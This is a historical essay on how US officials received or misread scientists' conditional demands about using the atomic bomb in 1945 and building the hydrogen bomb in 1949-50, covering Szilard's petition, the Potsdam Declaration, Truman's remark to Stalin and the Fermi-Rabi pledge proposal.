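Summaries of the reports and petitions also left out the scientists' conditions. Kirstein mainly argues that officials, and many historians after them, mistook conditional demands for flat opposition. Compton's covering letter for the Franck Report said the scientists wanted to outlaw the use of the bomb in war, but did not mention the circumstances in which they might have accepted an attack on Japan. Harrison told Stimson that they opposed using it "against any enemy country at this time". In 1946 Arneson wrote that Szilard's second petition urged the government not to use the bomb in the present war, omitting everything after the word "unless" in the petition.

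The request in the 3 July version of Szilard's petition contained no exception, although the reasoning did, so Compton was roughly right to call that version a request for no use. Kirstein goes too far when he treats both versions of the petition as equally conditional and blames Compton for inventing a difference between them. Harrison also has a partial excuse, because Franck's group had left the requirement of allied consent out of their own summary.

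Compton made a different mistake about the second version. In his 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, he wrote that other scientists' objections had forced Szilard to rephrase the petition so as to "approve use of the weapons after giving suitable warning", as Kirstein quotes him. The petition did not approve use, and it left the decision open even if Japan refused to surrender. Compton read a necessary condition as permission, while Arneson, who also handled the petition, read the same sentence as a ban. Neither reading required the government to do anything about its surrender terms.

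Colonel Nichols gave Groves a simpler account on 25 July, writing that "the more informed individuals" at the Met Lab had refused to sign the first petition because they supported the present plans. Some no doubt did, but only 15 per cent of the voters had chosen the procedure closest to those plans. Nichols could claim wider support only by interpreting "military demonstration" as broadly as possible.

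Some of Szilard's opponents read him more carefully. At Oak Ridge the chemist George Parker and his colleague D. S. Ballantine circulated a counter-petition that accused Szilard of endangering the project's security. They wanted the bomb used without warning, yet they noted that Szilard would set the moral issue aside if the nation's life were in danger. Szilard's own account was less helpful. In his letter of 19 July to Compton, he wrote twice that the final petition stressed "the moral issue only", and he added that the signers disagreed about timing. Some favoured early use, in case delay made other nations suspect that America was hiding its monopoly. Others feared an arms race with Russia if a demonstration came before the United States had settled its postwar policy. Anyone who read this letter first would have expected a protest from a divided group, and might not have looked for a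 specific step the government could take.

Newman (2003), in *Moral Judgments and Wars of the Twentieth Century*, blames the scientists. He calls the Franck Report "so internally inconsistent as to be incoherent", because it says the first bombs would be too weak to break Japan's will but terrible enough to horrify the world. Those claims are consistent, since an attack can appal neutral countries and still fail to move a government whose main cities have already burned. Newman has a stronger complaint about the recommendations, which changed with the prospects for international control and left Stimson to work out which of them applied. Still, Compton and Arneson also got the petition's condition wrong, though it was only one sentence long.

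### Truman and the "purely military" target

Truman may have misunderstood something more basic than the scientists' wishes. Wellerstein argues that he did not know the first target was a city.

Truman wrote in his Potsdam journal on 25 July, the day after Stimson spoke to him about Kyoto, that he had told Stimson to aim the bomb at "military objectives and soldiers and sailors" and to spare women and children. He wrote that it would not fall on the old capital, Kyoto, or the new one, Tokyo, and that "The target will be a purely military one". The Allies would first issue a warning asking Japan to surrender, though he was sure that Japan would not. On the same day, the Army completed an order to attack cities, with Hiroshima first on the list.

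Most scholars have not taken these lines as a record of what Truman believed. Wellerstein told Thomas (2026), in *Alex Wellerstein on the craft of nuclear history*, that he came to take them that way by reading the entry as Truman's account of the conversation about Kyoto, which had been the leading candidate for the first bomb. *A "purely military" target* (Wellerstein, 2018) argues that Stimson, to save Kyoto, stressed how civilian it was and contrasted it with Hiroshima's military status. It argues that Truman took the contrast to be sharper than Stimson had made it, and did not realize that Hiroshima was also a city rather than just a military base.

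Stimson's diary gives this some support. His entry for 24 July is about the strategic risk that bitterness over Kyoto would push the Japanese towards the Russians. Only Truman's version mentions women and children, so the two men seem to have left the conversation with different ideas of what they had agreed. Wellerstein points out that Stimson's notes on his briefings contain no indication that he told Truman civilians would be killed. A sample announcement prepared for Truman named the target as "Nagasaki Naval Base". Truman later described Hiroshima in public as a military base, and a draft of his radio address of 9 August had called it "purely a military base". Wellerstein has also found no evidence from the time that Truman saw the strike order, which Stimson and General Marshall approved.

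Truman may also have misjudged the number of bombs. On 24 July Stimson showed him a telegram from Harrison that scheduled the first bomb "of tested type" for about 6 August and the second for about 24 August. The tested type was the plutonium design exploded at Trinity. The telegram did not mention the uranium bomb, which was nearly ready and did not need a test. Truman was delighted with the schedule, but taken at face value it meant one bomb in early August and no other for more than two weeks.

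However, Truman had heard the Interim Committee's advice, though this is weaker evidence than it looks. According to the Army's study, the committee recommended to him "a military target surrounded by other buildings", but the committee's own minutes describe a plant surrounded by workers' homes. If Truman heard the version with "other buildings", it could have helped to mislead him.

The bomb's power is a better reason to doubt that Truman believed it would spare women and children. In the same journal entry, he wrote that the Trinity explosion had knocked men down 10,000 yards away, nearly six miles. Four days earlier, Stimson had brought him Groves's report, which put the energy at 15,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT. To believe that such a weapon would spare women and children, Truman had to imagine a base with no town for miles around, or else not think about it. He might also have been consoling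 himself, or writing for posterity. The historian Peter Kuznick notes that Hiroshima had some military significance, including an army headquarters, so Truman could have used "military base" to exaggerate something he knew to be partly true.

Wellerstein states his thesis with some caution, calling it "more likely than not" in Next Big Idea Club's *What You May Not Know About Truman*. He also told Thomas that knowledge is often a mixture of half-understandings, whereas diplomatic historians tend to ask only whether someone knew something. This suggests a weaker version of his thesis, in which Truman had a vague picture of a military target, nobody corrected it, and he did not ask. That version is easier to accept than the strong one.

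Early responses have been favorable. The historian Ross, in *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein’s The Most Awful Responsibility*, finds the argument compelling and considers it the book's most original and provocative. A writer in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Truman Wasn't the Decider* (2025), who is a friend of Wellerstein's, thinks it fits the timeline better than the usual account, which goes back to Stimson's 1947 article. The book also won the Truman Library Institute's 2026 book award. This praise does little to test the argument. The older view, stated in the U.S. Army study, is that the decision was Truman's "and his alone". That view does not depend on the reading of a single journal entry, and Wellerstein himself says most scholars still read that entry differently from him.

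### A condition on a decision the President did not recognise

If Wellerstein is right, even prompt delivery of the petition might have made little difference. A condition on a decision works only if the official recognises that decision when it comes. If the minister in the minefield example believes that the strait carries only warships, he will see no point in sending charts to merchant ships, however clearly the engineers have written.

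The petition might have corrected Truman's mistake, but its final version was less likely to do so than the first. On 3 July Szilard had written of "the destruction of Japanese cities". The 17 July version referred instead to "attacks by atomic bombs" and left out the paragraphs on the bombing of cities. Szilard's colleagues knew what an atomic bomb would be used for, but a President who thought the target was a base would not have read in the new text that Japanese cities were to be destroyed.

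Truman might have thought he was doing what the largest group of Chicago voters wanted. He seems to have understood the plan to be that one bomb would hit a military target, and Japan would then have until about 24 August to reconsider. That is close to a narrow reading of procedure 2. But the bomb destroyed a city, and the next one followed three days later. Truman could have wrongly believed that the plan met the scientists' condition without anyone deceiving him about what the condition was.

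Stimson and Marshall, however, approved the strike order knowing what was on it, so a mistake about the target cannot explain why they went ahead.

Truman intervened after Nagasaki. On 10 August Groves reported to Marshall that the next plutonium bomb would be ready for use within about a week, ahead of schedule. Marshall wrote at the bottom of the report that the bomb was "not to be released over Japan without express authority from the President." That afternoon, according to the diary of Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, Truman told his cabinet that he had ordered the atomic bombing to stop, because the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible and he did not like killing "all those kids". Wellerstein interprets this as the reaction of a man who had just learned what the bombs did. Japan had also offered to surrender that day, which gave Truman another reason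 to hold off. Marshall's note set the kind of condition the scientists had been trying to set, but Marshall specified who would decide whether it was met and addressed it to an officer who had to obey.

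## Whether the 1945 conditions were met at Potsdam

By the time Szilard's petition reached Stimson's office on 1 August 1945, its condition may already have been met. The signers had asked Truman not to use atomic bombs in the war unless the government had published detailed terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. On 26 July the United States, Britain and China published terms from Potsdam, though not to satisfy the petitioners, and Japan's prime minister told journalists that his government could only ignore them.

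On 16 June the Scientific Panel advised the government to tell Russia, France and China about the bomb before using it. Officials took up the advice and discussed it for five weeks, but Truman's eventual remark to Stalin left most of it out.

### The terms Japan received

The fifth paragraph of the Potsdam Declaration, in the State Department's *Proclamation by the Heads of Governments* (1945), begins, "Following are our terms. We will not deviate from them." Japan would lose its empire and keep its four main islands, plus whatever minor islands the Allies chose. Allied troops would occupy points in the country until its power to make war was gone. The Allies would disarm its forces, try its war criminals and take reparations. The troops would leave once the Japanese people had freely established "a peacefully inclined and responsible government".

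The ninth paragraph of the Potsdam Declaration comes close to giving the assurance of a peaceful life that the petition's signers had wanted but left out of their condition. It said disarmed soldiers could go home "with the opportunity to lead peaceful and productive lives". The Allies also said they did not want to enslave the Japanese and would allow them peacetime industry, access to raw materials and eventually a place in world trade. The Truman Library Institute stresses these promises and concludes that the declaration gave the Japanese a way out of the war.

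In the declaration, the Allies did not specify which points they would occupy, how much they would take in reparations or whom they would try. Few governments could settle such things before a surrender, so it would be harsh to fail the declaration for leaving them open. The omission of the emperor's future is more serious, because officials removed a sentence about it from the draft.

Joseph Grew, the Acting Secretary of State and a former ambassador to Tokyo, warned Truman in June that leaving the emperor's position unclear would prolong the war. John McCloy, Stimson's assistant secretary, was helping to draft the declaration. According to Burr, he wrote on 29 June that a promise about the emperor might cause trouble at home, but that the people who knew Japan best saw "very little likelihood of acceptance" without one. On 2 July Stimson sent Truman a draft that contained such a promise,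 with a covering letter printed as *The Secretary of War (Stimson) to the President*. Cordell Hull, a former Secretary of State, objected to the promise in mid-July. Byrnes, who now held that post, was already inclined to remove it.

In a note about the draft, Stimson gave way and accepted the Joint Chiefs' rewording of the twelfth paragraph, which dealt with Japan's future government. He then tried to get the same assurance to the Japanese by another route. According to *Stimson diary* (Stimson, 1945), on 24 July he asked Truman to watch whether the Japanese were "hanging fire" on that one point and, if so, to reassure them through diplomatic channels. Truman replied that he had this in mind and would take care of it.

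That conversation is the best evidence that the petition's condition was not met. The signers wanted Japan to know the terms "which will be imposed", but two days before the declaration Truman was prepared to offer better terms than those he was about to publish. One could reply that he had decided nothing about the emperor, and that a government cannot publish a term it has not fixed. The declaration's twelfth paragraph did leave the form of government to the Japanese people. But terms published "in detail" ought to cover at least the emperor's position, since the government's own experts expected Japan's answer to depend on it.

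The petition required only that Japan know the terms, so whether a promise about the emperor would have ended the war is a separate question. The historian Herbert Bix thinks it probably would not have. Even after Hiroshima and the Soviet declaration of war, members of Japan's Supreme War Council wanted to hold out for at least four conditions, including voluntary disarmament and no occupation. The Allies had published their terms on both points clearly enough, and these members were rejecting them.

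### Japan's answer

The declaration ended by threatening "prompt and utter destruction" if Japan did not surrender, but it did not mention an atomic bomb. The Oak Ridge petitioners and Bard had wanted Japan told about the weapon. Szilard's condition did not require this, so the declaration met his condition on this point. It still gave Japan a poor basis for a decision, because American bombers had been burning Japanese cities for months and a minister in Tokyo could easily have read the threat as meaning more raids.

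Officials had a practical reason for being vague. Stimson, as quoted in The Spectator (1959), thought that even the New Mexico test could not prove that any given bomb would explode over its target. He believed nothing would have damaged the effort to obtain a surrender more than a warning followed by a dud. This is a good argument against announcing a particular bomb on a particular day, but it is less persuasive against telling Japan that such bombs existed, since one failure would not have shown that the next bomb would fail.

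Prime Minister Kantaro Suzuki answered journalists with the word *mokusatsu*, translated as "ignore" in Burr's collection, and promised to fight "to the bitter end". The Department of Energy's *Potsdam and the Final Decision to Use the Bomb* gives 29 July as the date of Japan's rejection. In private, Foreign Minister Shigenori Togo told Naotake Sato, his ambassador in Moscow, that the government was adopting "a policy of careful study". American codebreakers were reading these cables. In one they summarised on 2 August, Togo said it was difficult to decide on peace conditions "all at once" and that he was collecting views.

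Togo was waiting partly because he hoped that the Soviet Union would mediate. Truman and Churchill had not asked Stalin to sign the declaration, and the absence of his name raised questions in Tokyo about where he stood. (The Department of Energy's history lists Stalin among those who issued it, but the official text names only the American, British and Chinese leaders, and Truman wrote all three signatures himself.) The Allies also set no deadline for Japan's answer, writing only "We shall brook no delay."

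Japan probably did refuse the terms. Its prime minister had rejected them in public, and Togo had cabled earlier in July that the whole country would fight for as long as the enemy demanded unconditional surrender. The historians Barton Bernstein, Richard Frank and Tsuyoshi Hasegawa, who disagree about much else, all read the intercepts of late July and early August as showing that Japan was far from ready to give up. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, also declared that Japan had refused, but he was announcing his country's entry into the war and had his own reasons to say so. The petition named no one to judge whether Japan had refused. A strict judge might have held that a government still collecting views had not refused anything, and asked for a deadline.

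### The order of 25 July

The Army received its order to bomb before Japan received any surrender terms. Marshall asked for a draft of the order on 22 July. The next day Harrison cabled Stimson that the targets were Hiroshima, Kokura and Niigata, in that order of preference (Harrison, 1945, *The Acting Chairman of the Interim Committee (Harrison) to the Secretary*). Groves wrote the order, and General Thomas Handy, who was acting for Marshall in Washington, signed it on 25 July. *Official Bombing Order, July 25, 1945* (Groves, 1945) required the air force to drop its first bomb as soon as the weather allowed visual bombing "after about 3 August". It was to drop further bombs as the project's staff made them ready, without new authorisation.

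The date of Groves's order does not by itself breach the petition's condition, because the signers wanted to prevent the use of the bomb and an order can be withdrawn, as Truman showed on 10 August when he stopped the attacks. But to meet the condition, the order needed to tell the air force to wait for word that Japan had refused. It did not, so the bombing would go ahead even if Japan never answered.

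Byrnes later described the plan in a way that brings out the difference. In his memoir, which the State Department's *Editor’s Note* quotes, Truman told Stalin that the Americans planned to use a new bomb very soon "unless Japan surrendered". Compare the two rules:

- Truman's, as Byrnes gives it: use the bomb unless Japan surrenders.
- The petition's: do not use the bomb unless Japan, knowing the terms, has refused to surrender, and even then decide afresh.

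If Japan surrendered, neither rule allowed an attack. The first rule called for an attack if Japan refused outright or said nothing definite. The second called for a decision after an outright refusal and forbade an attack if Japan said nothing definite. Suzuki's answer was close enough to a refusal that the bombing of Hiroshima looks compatible with both rules, but the government was following only the first.

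There is much less evidence that the signers' second request, for Truman to decide afresh if Japan refused to surrender, was met. The Department of Energy calls the final decision "decidedly anticlimactic" and places it on 25 July, before the declaration. The cables from the air base on Tinian in the days after Suzuki's answer were about the weather, which delayed the attack, and show no sign that anyone was waiting for Truman to reconsider.

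Truman's defenders could say that he had already allowed for Japan's refusal, since he wrote in his journal on 25 July that he was sure Japan would not accept, and that deciding again would have been a formality. That answer would be enough for a military plan, but the petitioners wanted him to weigh the moral responsibilities involved. If Wellerstein is right that Truman thought the target was a military base, Truman had not yet weighed the main responsibility. So the first request was arguably met as worded, though with real doubt about the emperor, and the second was not.

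### Whose idea the warning was

None of this is evidence that the petition had any effect. Work on the declaration had begun before Szilard drafted the first version of his petition. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Committee of Three* (1945) record that on 26 June Stimson read Grew and James Forrestal, the Secretary of the Navy, a draft memorandum on a warning to Japan. Truman dated the idea even earlier. In a postwar note held by the Truman Library, he recalled the 18 June meeting about the invasion of Japan and wrote that he had then suggested giving Japan a chance to surrender once the bomb had been tested. "That plan was followed", he wrote, and Japan refused.

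Truman's recollection may be too tidy, but the petition arrived six days after the Allies published the Potsdam Declaration and a week after Handy signed the bombing order. It came too late to influence either, so any match between its conditions and the government's actions was a coincidence.

The government's reasons also affected the timing. A War Department paper of 29 June recommended issuing the declaration just before the bombardment of Japan reached its peak, and Stimson or someone in his office wrote "S1", the code name for the bomb, beside that advice. Stimson had wanted to warn Japan early, which would have given Tokyo longer to study the terms. In a 17 July diary entry printed by the State Department (1945), he wrote that Byrnes opposed this and had a timetable to which Truman had apparently agreed, so Stimson "pressed it no further". Officials timed the warning to fit the bomb's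 schedule, although the petitioners had wanted the bomb held back until Japan was warned.

Hasegawa goes further, arguing that Truman knew Japan would reject any demand that did not promise to keep the monarchy, and that he needed the rejection to justify dropping the bomb. If so, Truman wanted the refusal that the petitioners had made a condition for using it. There are more ordinary explanations for omitting the promise. McCloy had mentioned the likely reaction at home, and General George Lincoln, an Army planner, feared that softer terms would invite negotiation and prolong the war. Truman did expect a refusal, which is part of Hasegawa's case, but that does not show he needed one.

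### The Scientific Panel's advice to tell the allies

In the Panel's report of 16 June, Compton and the three other physicists first recommended that, before using atomic weapons, the government advise "not only Britain, but also Russia, France, and China" that it had made considerable progress on them and that they might be ready during the present war. They also wanted it to tell these countries that it "would welcome suggestions" on how the countries could all cooperate so that the development improved international relations. Historians usually remember the report for its second point, that the physicists saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use.

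The Panel recommended telling the allies and, separately, supported military use, but it did not write that military use must wait until the allies had been told. It did ask for the notice "before the weapons are used", and *The Manhattan Project* takes the Panel's view to be that the attack should come "only after the United States informed its allies". That seems a fair reading, but the loose wording allowed an official to accept the support for military use and treat the notice as a detail to settle later.

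Unlike the petitioners, the Panel got a hearing. The Interim Committee had asked for its opinion, received it within days and discussed it. Nobody hid the report in a file or mistook it for a protest. If scientists could bind the government by properly delivering a condition to people who respected them, the Panel's condition had a good chance.

It also conflicted with existing policy. The Department of Energy's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb* reports that Truman and Stimson had agreed on 6 June that the President would stall if the Soviets asked about atomic weapons at Potsdam. Any later partnership would depend on what Stimson called quid pro quos, which were settlements of the disputes over Poland, Romania, Yugoslavia and Manchuria.

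Over the next five weeks the advice changed as follows:

| Step | Who would hear of the bomb | What they would hear | Invitation to suggest ways to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific Panel, 16 June | Britain, Russia, France and China | Progress on atomic weapons, perhaps ready for use in this war | Yes, before use |
| Interim Committee, 21 June | Stalin, at Potsdam | The United States was preparing to use a new kind of weapon against Japan | None in the summaries of its decision |
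| Stimson's plan, 4 July | Stalin, if he proved frank on other matters | Work on atomic fission for war, good progress, an attempt to use it soon | A discussion, but only after successful use |
| Truman, 24 July | Stalin | A new weapon of unusual destructive force | No |

At its meeting of 21 June, the Interim Committee removed France and China from the list of allies to be told about the bomb. It also seems to have removed the invitation, which was the Panel's reason for telling anyone. Accounts differ on how much the committee wanted Stalin told. According to the Department of Energy, it proposed that Truman mention a new kind of weapon, while Burr describes its advice as informing Stalin about the atomic project. Even the more limited advice went further than stalling. *The Manhattan Project* states that the committee "sided with the position advanced by the Scientific Panel", but it did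 so fully only on the bombing and partly on what to tell the allies.

France was probably easy to drop. On 6 June, Truman and Stimson had also discussed a quarrel with Charles de Gaulle over French troops in Italy, and Stimson regarded de Gaulle as "psychopathic". It is less clear why China was dropped. Five weeks after that decision, its president's name was on an ultimatum that threatened Japan with utter destruction but did not mention the weapon.

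Stimson described his version on 4 July to the Combined Policy Committee, which managed atomic collaboration with Britain and had just noted British agreement to the bombing. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945), he worried that if Truman said nothing at Potsdam and the Americans used the bomb a few weeks later, the three main allies would find it hard to be frank with each other again. He had therefore advised Truman to "watch the atmosphere". If the Soviets were frank on other questions, Truman might tell Stalin about the work on atomic fission and the coming attempt to use it as a weapon. If the attempt succeeded, the governments would need to discuss how to handle the weapon in the interests of world peace. If Stalin pressed for more at once, Truman could decline.

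This plan was in some ways closer to the Panel's than the committee's had been. It mentioned atomic fission and allowed for a discussion with the Soviets. But Stimson had moved that discussion to after the attack, too late for any suggestion to affect the bomb's first use. The Panel had also wanted the United States to tell the Soviets about the bomb before using it, whereas Stimson wanted to tell them only once they had behaved well. If they behaved badly, Truman could say nothing and the bombing would still go ahead.

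### What Truman told Stalin

The successful test in New Mexico gave the Americans another reason to say little. According to the Department of Energy, it greatly reduced Truman's need for Soviet help against Japan, and that help would give the Soviets a say in Japan's future. Churchill drew a different lesson from Groves's report on the test. According to Stimson's diary entry on their conversation at Potsdam, quoted in another State Department *Editor's Note*, Churchill no longer worried about giving the Russians information and thought it could strengthen the Western position in the talks. The four men present agreed that it was advisable to tell the Russians at least that the work was under way and that the Americans intended to use the weapon. By then they saw this notice as a bargaining move, whereas the Panel had meant it to begin cooperation.

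On 24 July, after the day's formal session, Truman walked round the table to Stalin. No official record of what he said has been found, but the State Department prints four later accounts. Truman wrote that he "casually mentioned" a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Admiral William Leahy, his chief of staff, recalled that Truman described it as more potent than anything yet seen in war. Byrnes gave the fullest account, in which Truman also disclosed the plan to use the weapon soon. Churchill watched from about five yards away, and Truman told him afterwards that Stalin "never asked a question".

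The accounts differ even on whether Truman had an interpreter with him. Churchill saw the two leaders alone with their interpreters, while the Department of Energy writes that Truman approached Stalin without one. Truman may have left his own behind and relied on Stalin's. He does not call the weapon atomic or ask for suggestions in any of the four accounts.

Stalin's calm misled the Americans. Leahy reported that Stalin did not seem to have "any conception of what Truman was talking about". Soviet intelligence had been sending Stalin information about the project since the autumn of 1941, so Truman kept very little from him by being discreet. Truman also lost any credit for candour, because Stalin could compare the remark with what he already knew.

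The officials' reasons were sensible. They had real disputes with Stalin over eastern Europe, they did not know how much his spies had learned, and a direct offer to cooperate might have brought demands for technical information that they were not ready to meet. Those reasons would have justified telling the Panel that its advice was unwise, but they do not show that the government followed it. The Panel had not asked for the release of any designs, and Truman could have said the word "atomic" and invited suggestions without revealing how to build a bomb.

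This is substituted compliance. The advice, together with similar advice from other scientists that Harrison passed to Stimson on 26 June, probably helped to move the government from stalling to saying something, though Stimson's own worry about frankness also contributed. In Dahl's sense, the scientists may have had some power over whether Truman spoke to Stalin, but they had no detectable power over the bombing, which was the decision their condition concerned. Handy signed the order the day after Truman's remark, and no one delayed it to inform France and China or to ask Stalin for his views.

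No official seems to have declared that Truman's remark to Stalin satisfied the Panel's advice. Officials changed the task gradually, each time working from the previous version rather than the Panel's report. By 24 July the remaining task was to mention a weapon to Stalin, which Truman did. The minister in the minefield example made a single decision to give his weak broadcast, and one of his engineers might have protested that a broadcast is not a chart. The Panel's members had no similar moment at which to object, even if someone had told them what was happening.

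Stalin had a fuller conversation about the bomb on 8 August, two days after Hiroshima, when the American ambassador, Averell Harriman, met him to discuss the war. They talked about the bomb's effect on Japan and how difficult it was to build, and Stalin said that Soviet scientists were working on one too.

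## Conditions that depended on the Soviet Union in the hydrogen bomb debate

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. An American plane picked up the radioactive debris over the North Pacific, and Truman announced the explosion on 23 September. Less than two weeks later Lewis Strauss urged his fellow members of the Atomic Energy Commission, which now ran the American nuclear programme, to make an intensive effort to build the "Super", or hydrogen bomb. In the design then under study, an atomic bomb would heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused. Nobody knew whether this would work. If it did, the bomb would release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as an atomic bomb, and its builders could make it more powerful still by adding cheap fuel.

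The Commission asked its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), for an opinion. The committee met in Washington at the end of October, with Oppenheimer as chair. Its members included Conant, Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi. Eight of the nine members attended, as Glenn Seaborg was in Europe. None of the eight would endorse a high-priority programme, but they disagreed about whether American restraint should depend on what the Soviet Union did.

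### The two annexes

Oppenheimer, Conant and four others signed the majority annex, which held that "a super bomb should never be produced". Their recommendation did not depend on what the Soviet government did. They thought that using the bomb would mean deciding to kill a vast number of civilians, and that it might become a weapon of genocide. An American programme would not deter the Soviets from building one, they wrote, and if the Soviets used it, America's large stock of atomic bombs would be a comparably effective reply. They hoped that the United States could limit the totality of war "by example".

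Fermi and Rabi wrote the other annex. They called the bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted Truman to tell the world that starting to develop it was wrong, and at the same time to invite other nations to join "a solemn pledge" not to develop or construct such weapons. They did not say what the United States should do if the Soviets declined, so anyone who read only this annex could have taken it for another flat refusal. The condition appears in the main report, where Oppenheimer explained that some members wanted the American commitment to be "conditional on the response of the Soviet government". The Franck Report, by contrast, left its condition out of the summary.

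Neither Fermi nor Rabi favored restraint at first. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) quotes a diary entry in which Fermi argued on the Saturday that the country must explore the weapon and build it, and could decide separately whether to use it. Rabi expected the government to go ahead whatever the committee advised. By Sunday both had moved to a position between the bomb's advocates and the committee's majority.

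### A condition in a rival's hands

Fermi and Rabi's demand can be restated in the form used for the 1945 Chicago petition, as a condition that the United States not build the hydrogen bomb unless the Soviet Union had refused a mutual pledge or broken one. Truman could offer the pledge, but the outcome depended on Stalin's response. The Chicago petition had also depended on a foreign government, because Japan had to refuse the surrender terms. A refusal happens once and usually in the open, but a government must keep a pledge for years and can break it in secret, so a condition based on a pledge requires continued monitoring of the rival.

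A condition that depends on a rival's answer gives the rival control over how long the constraint lasts. Truman could have done everything Fermi and Rabi asked, received a refusal from Stalin, and been free to build the bomb a week later. For an official who wanted the bomb and expected a refusal, the main risk of making the offer was delay. He could avoid that by assuming the Soviets would refuse and going ahead without asking them.

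Henry Smyth, the physicist among the five commissioners, opposed the bomb but disliked this kind of condition. He told Truman that he did not want "to make our position dependent on some specific act or statement by the Russians", or to have the threat of the bomb hanging over negotiations. He preferred that the United States decide against the weapon, propose new talks on international control, and review its decision if the talks failed. This left the choice to the United States, but it meant that Washington could reverse its decision without any Soviet refusal or breach.

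### How Fermi and Rabi expected to detect a breach

Fermi and Rabi thought that a pledge could work "even without control machinery", meaning without inspectors. They relied on the whole committee's view that only a full test would show whether a design worked, and that it might take many tests to find one that did. They considered it "highly probable" that the United States could detect the development leading to a test by "available physical means". They did not name the means, but a plane had just collected debris from a much smaller explosion. The commissioners also believed that they would detect the first Soviet test of a hydrogen bomb.

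Fermi and Rabi thought that if the Soviets broke the pledge, the atomic bombs the United States already had would be adequate retaliation for "the production or use" of the new weapon. If they were right, the United States could have refrained from building a hydrogen bomb whatever Stalin did, as the majority wanted, which weakens the case for a condition. Galison and Bernstein complain that Fermi and Rabi never explained why Soviet possession would make the weapon essential to America. Fermi and Rabi may have assumed that no President could stay out of a race the Soviets had visibly entered, but their annex doesn't make that argument.

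The pledge also covered activities that no one could check. It prohibited development and construction, but the American planes could detect only an explosion. Soviet physicists could have spent years on theory and materials before a test revealed their work, and the commissioners thought the United States would need at least three years to develop a bomb. The American government would also have decided whether anyone had broken the pledge, because it owned the planes and the laboratories. But it would have relied on physical evidence, which is harder to interpret loosely than the words "in detail" in Szilard's petition.

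### From the committee to the President

Truman received the condition within ten days. The Commission had split three to two against the bomb, and its chairman, David Lilienthal, sent Truman the commissioners' joint memorandum and separate opinions in *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949). At the end of the joint memorandum, the commissioners reported that two advisers wanted Truman to announce that the United States would not proceed, "but only upon condition that Soviet Russia gives its pledge" to do the same. They attached the advisory committee's views as an appendix. Truman passed the memorandum to Dean Acheson, the Secretary of State, on 14 November.

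Read strictly, the commissioners' sentence makes a Soviet pledge necessary but not sufficient for American restraint, so a President could obtain the pledge and still build the bomb. Fermi and Rabi presumably meant the pledge to be enough. The sentence also omits Fermi and Rabi's argument about detection. The commissioners wrote that only a real bomb would provide a definitive test and that they expected to detect a Soviet one, but these points appear several pages earlier, in a list of technical premises. To see the argument, Truman would have had to connect the points himself or read the annex.

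Two commissioners who opposed renouncing the bomb, Strauss and Gordon Dean, wanted to approach Moscow secretly about controlling all weapons of mass destruction. Under their plan, the United States would build the bomb if this failed, "or if it is felt that the possibility cannot thus be soon exploited", provided the military agreed. The second clause would have let officials go ahead without approaching Moscow at all. The plan's scope also made failure more likely, because the two governments had been arguing about atomic control since 1946. A pledge about a single weapon that neither country had would have been a smaller request.

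Truman's eventual decision belongs in the same comparison:

| Proposal | What the United States would do first | How Soviet conduct would affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Majority annex | Renounce the bomb | Not at all |
| Fermi and Rabi | Call the programme wrong and invite a mutual pledge | A refusal or a breach would release the United States |
| Smyth | Decide against the bomb and propose new talks | Failed talks might lead to a review |
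| Dean and Strauss | Approach Moscow in secret | Failure, or expected failure, would lead to building |
| Truman, January 1950 | Continue the work | A satisfactory plan for international control would end it |

Most of the bomb's supporters argued against the majority's proposal. After talking to Oppenheimer, Acheson asked how anyone could persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. Strauss wrote to Truman that "a government of atheists" was unlikely to give up the weapon on moral grounds. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The United States Military Position* (1949) called it "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the bomb if the United States did not. These are strong arguments against renouncing the bomb unilaterally, but Fermi and Rabi's proposal did not rely on example or on Soviet morals, because it left the United States free to build the bomb if the Soviet Union did.

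Karl Compton, who now chaired the Defense Department's research board, came closer to answering Fermi and Rabi. On 9 November he wrote to Truman that the Soviets could not be trusted and that abstaining without inspection was foolish. Fermi and Rabi would have replied that no further inspection was needed because a test would itself reveal a violation. Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, accepted the idea of a bargain, but he wanted America to get the bomb first and then offer to give it up in exchange for an enforceable system of control.

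Nobody seems to have examined the two physicists' idea on its own. McGeorge Bundy, who had been President Kennedy's national security adviser, looked for such a study when he wrote about the decision in The New York Review of Books in 1982. He found no record that anyone had asked Fermi or Rabi to elaborate, no staff paper on the idea and no evidence that Acheson had studied it. The commissioners' memorandum did contain two options between renouncing the bomb and racing to build it, so Bundy goes too far when he adds that no one presented the President with any. Neither option, however, was the worked-out test ban that Bundy had in mind.

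Secrecy and tactics both played a part. Truman barred government employees and advisers from speaking publicly about the bomb. The committee members went home after their meeting, which Rabi later regretted, while Strauss, McMahon, Lawrence and Teller kept lobbying. In December Fermi wrote to Oppenheimer again, but his letter compared the military uses of the two kinds of bomb. Oppenheimer had stated the condition more clearly than those who proposed it. But he warned the diplomat George Kennan that any control plan less binding than the American proposal of 1946 would cause too much dispute within the government to affect the decision in time.

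Truman gave the question to Acheson, Lilienthal and Louis Johnson, the Secretary of Defense. On 31 January 1950 they recommended going ahead, Lilienthal reluctantly, and met the President for seven minutes. According to Acheson's assistant, Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?" When they nodded, he said there was no choice. That was the right question for judging the majority's proposal, but to judge the conditional one he also needed to know whether the Soviets would agree not to build the bomb and whether the Americans would find out if they cheated.

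Truman (1950), in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, announced that work on all atomic weapons would continue "until a satisfactory plan for international control of atomic energy is achieved". This reversed the default that Fermi and Rabi had proposed, under which no work would start unless the Soviets refused to give a pledge. Truman let work continue until the Soviets agreed to a plan that Washington considered satisfactory. Under Fermi and Rabi's proposal, the United States was not yet free to proceed, because nobody had asked the Soviet government for a pledge. On 10 March Truman secretly ordered preparations for producing the bomb, before scientists knew whether they could build one.

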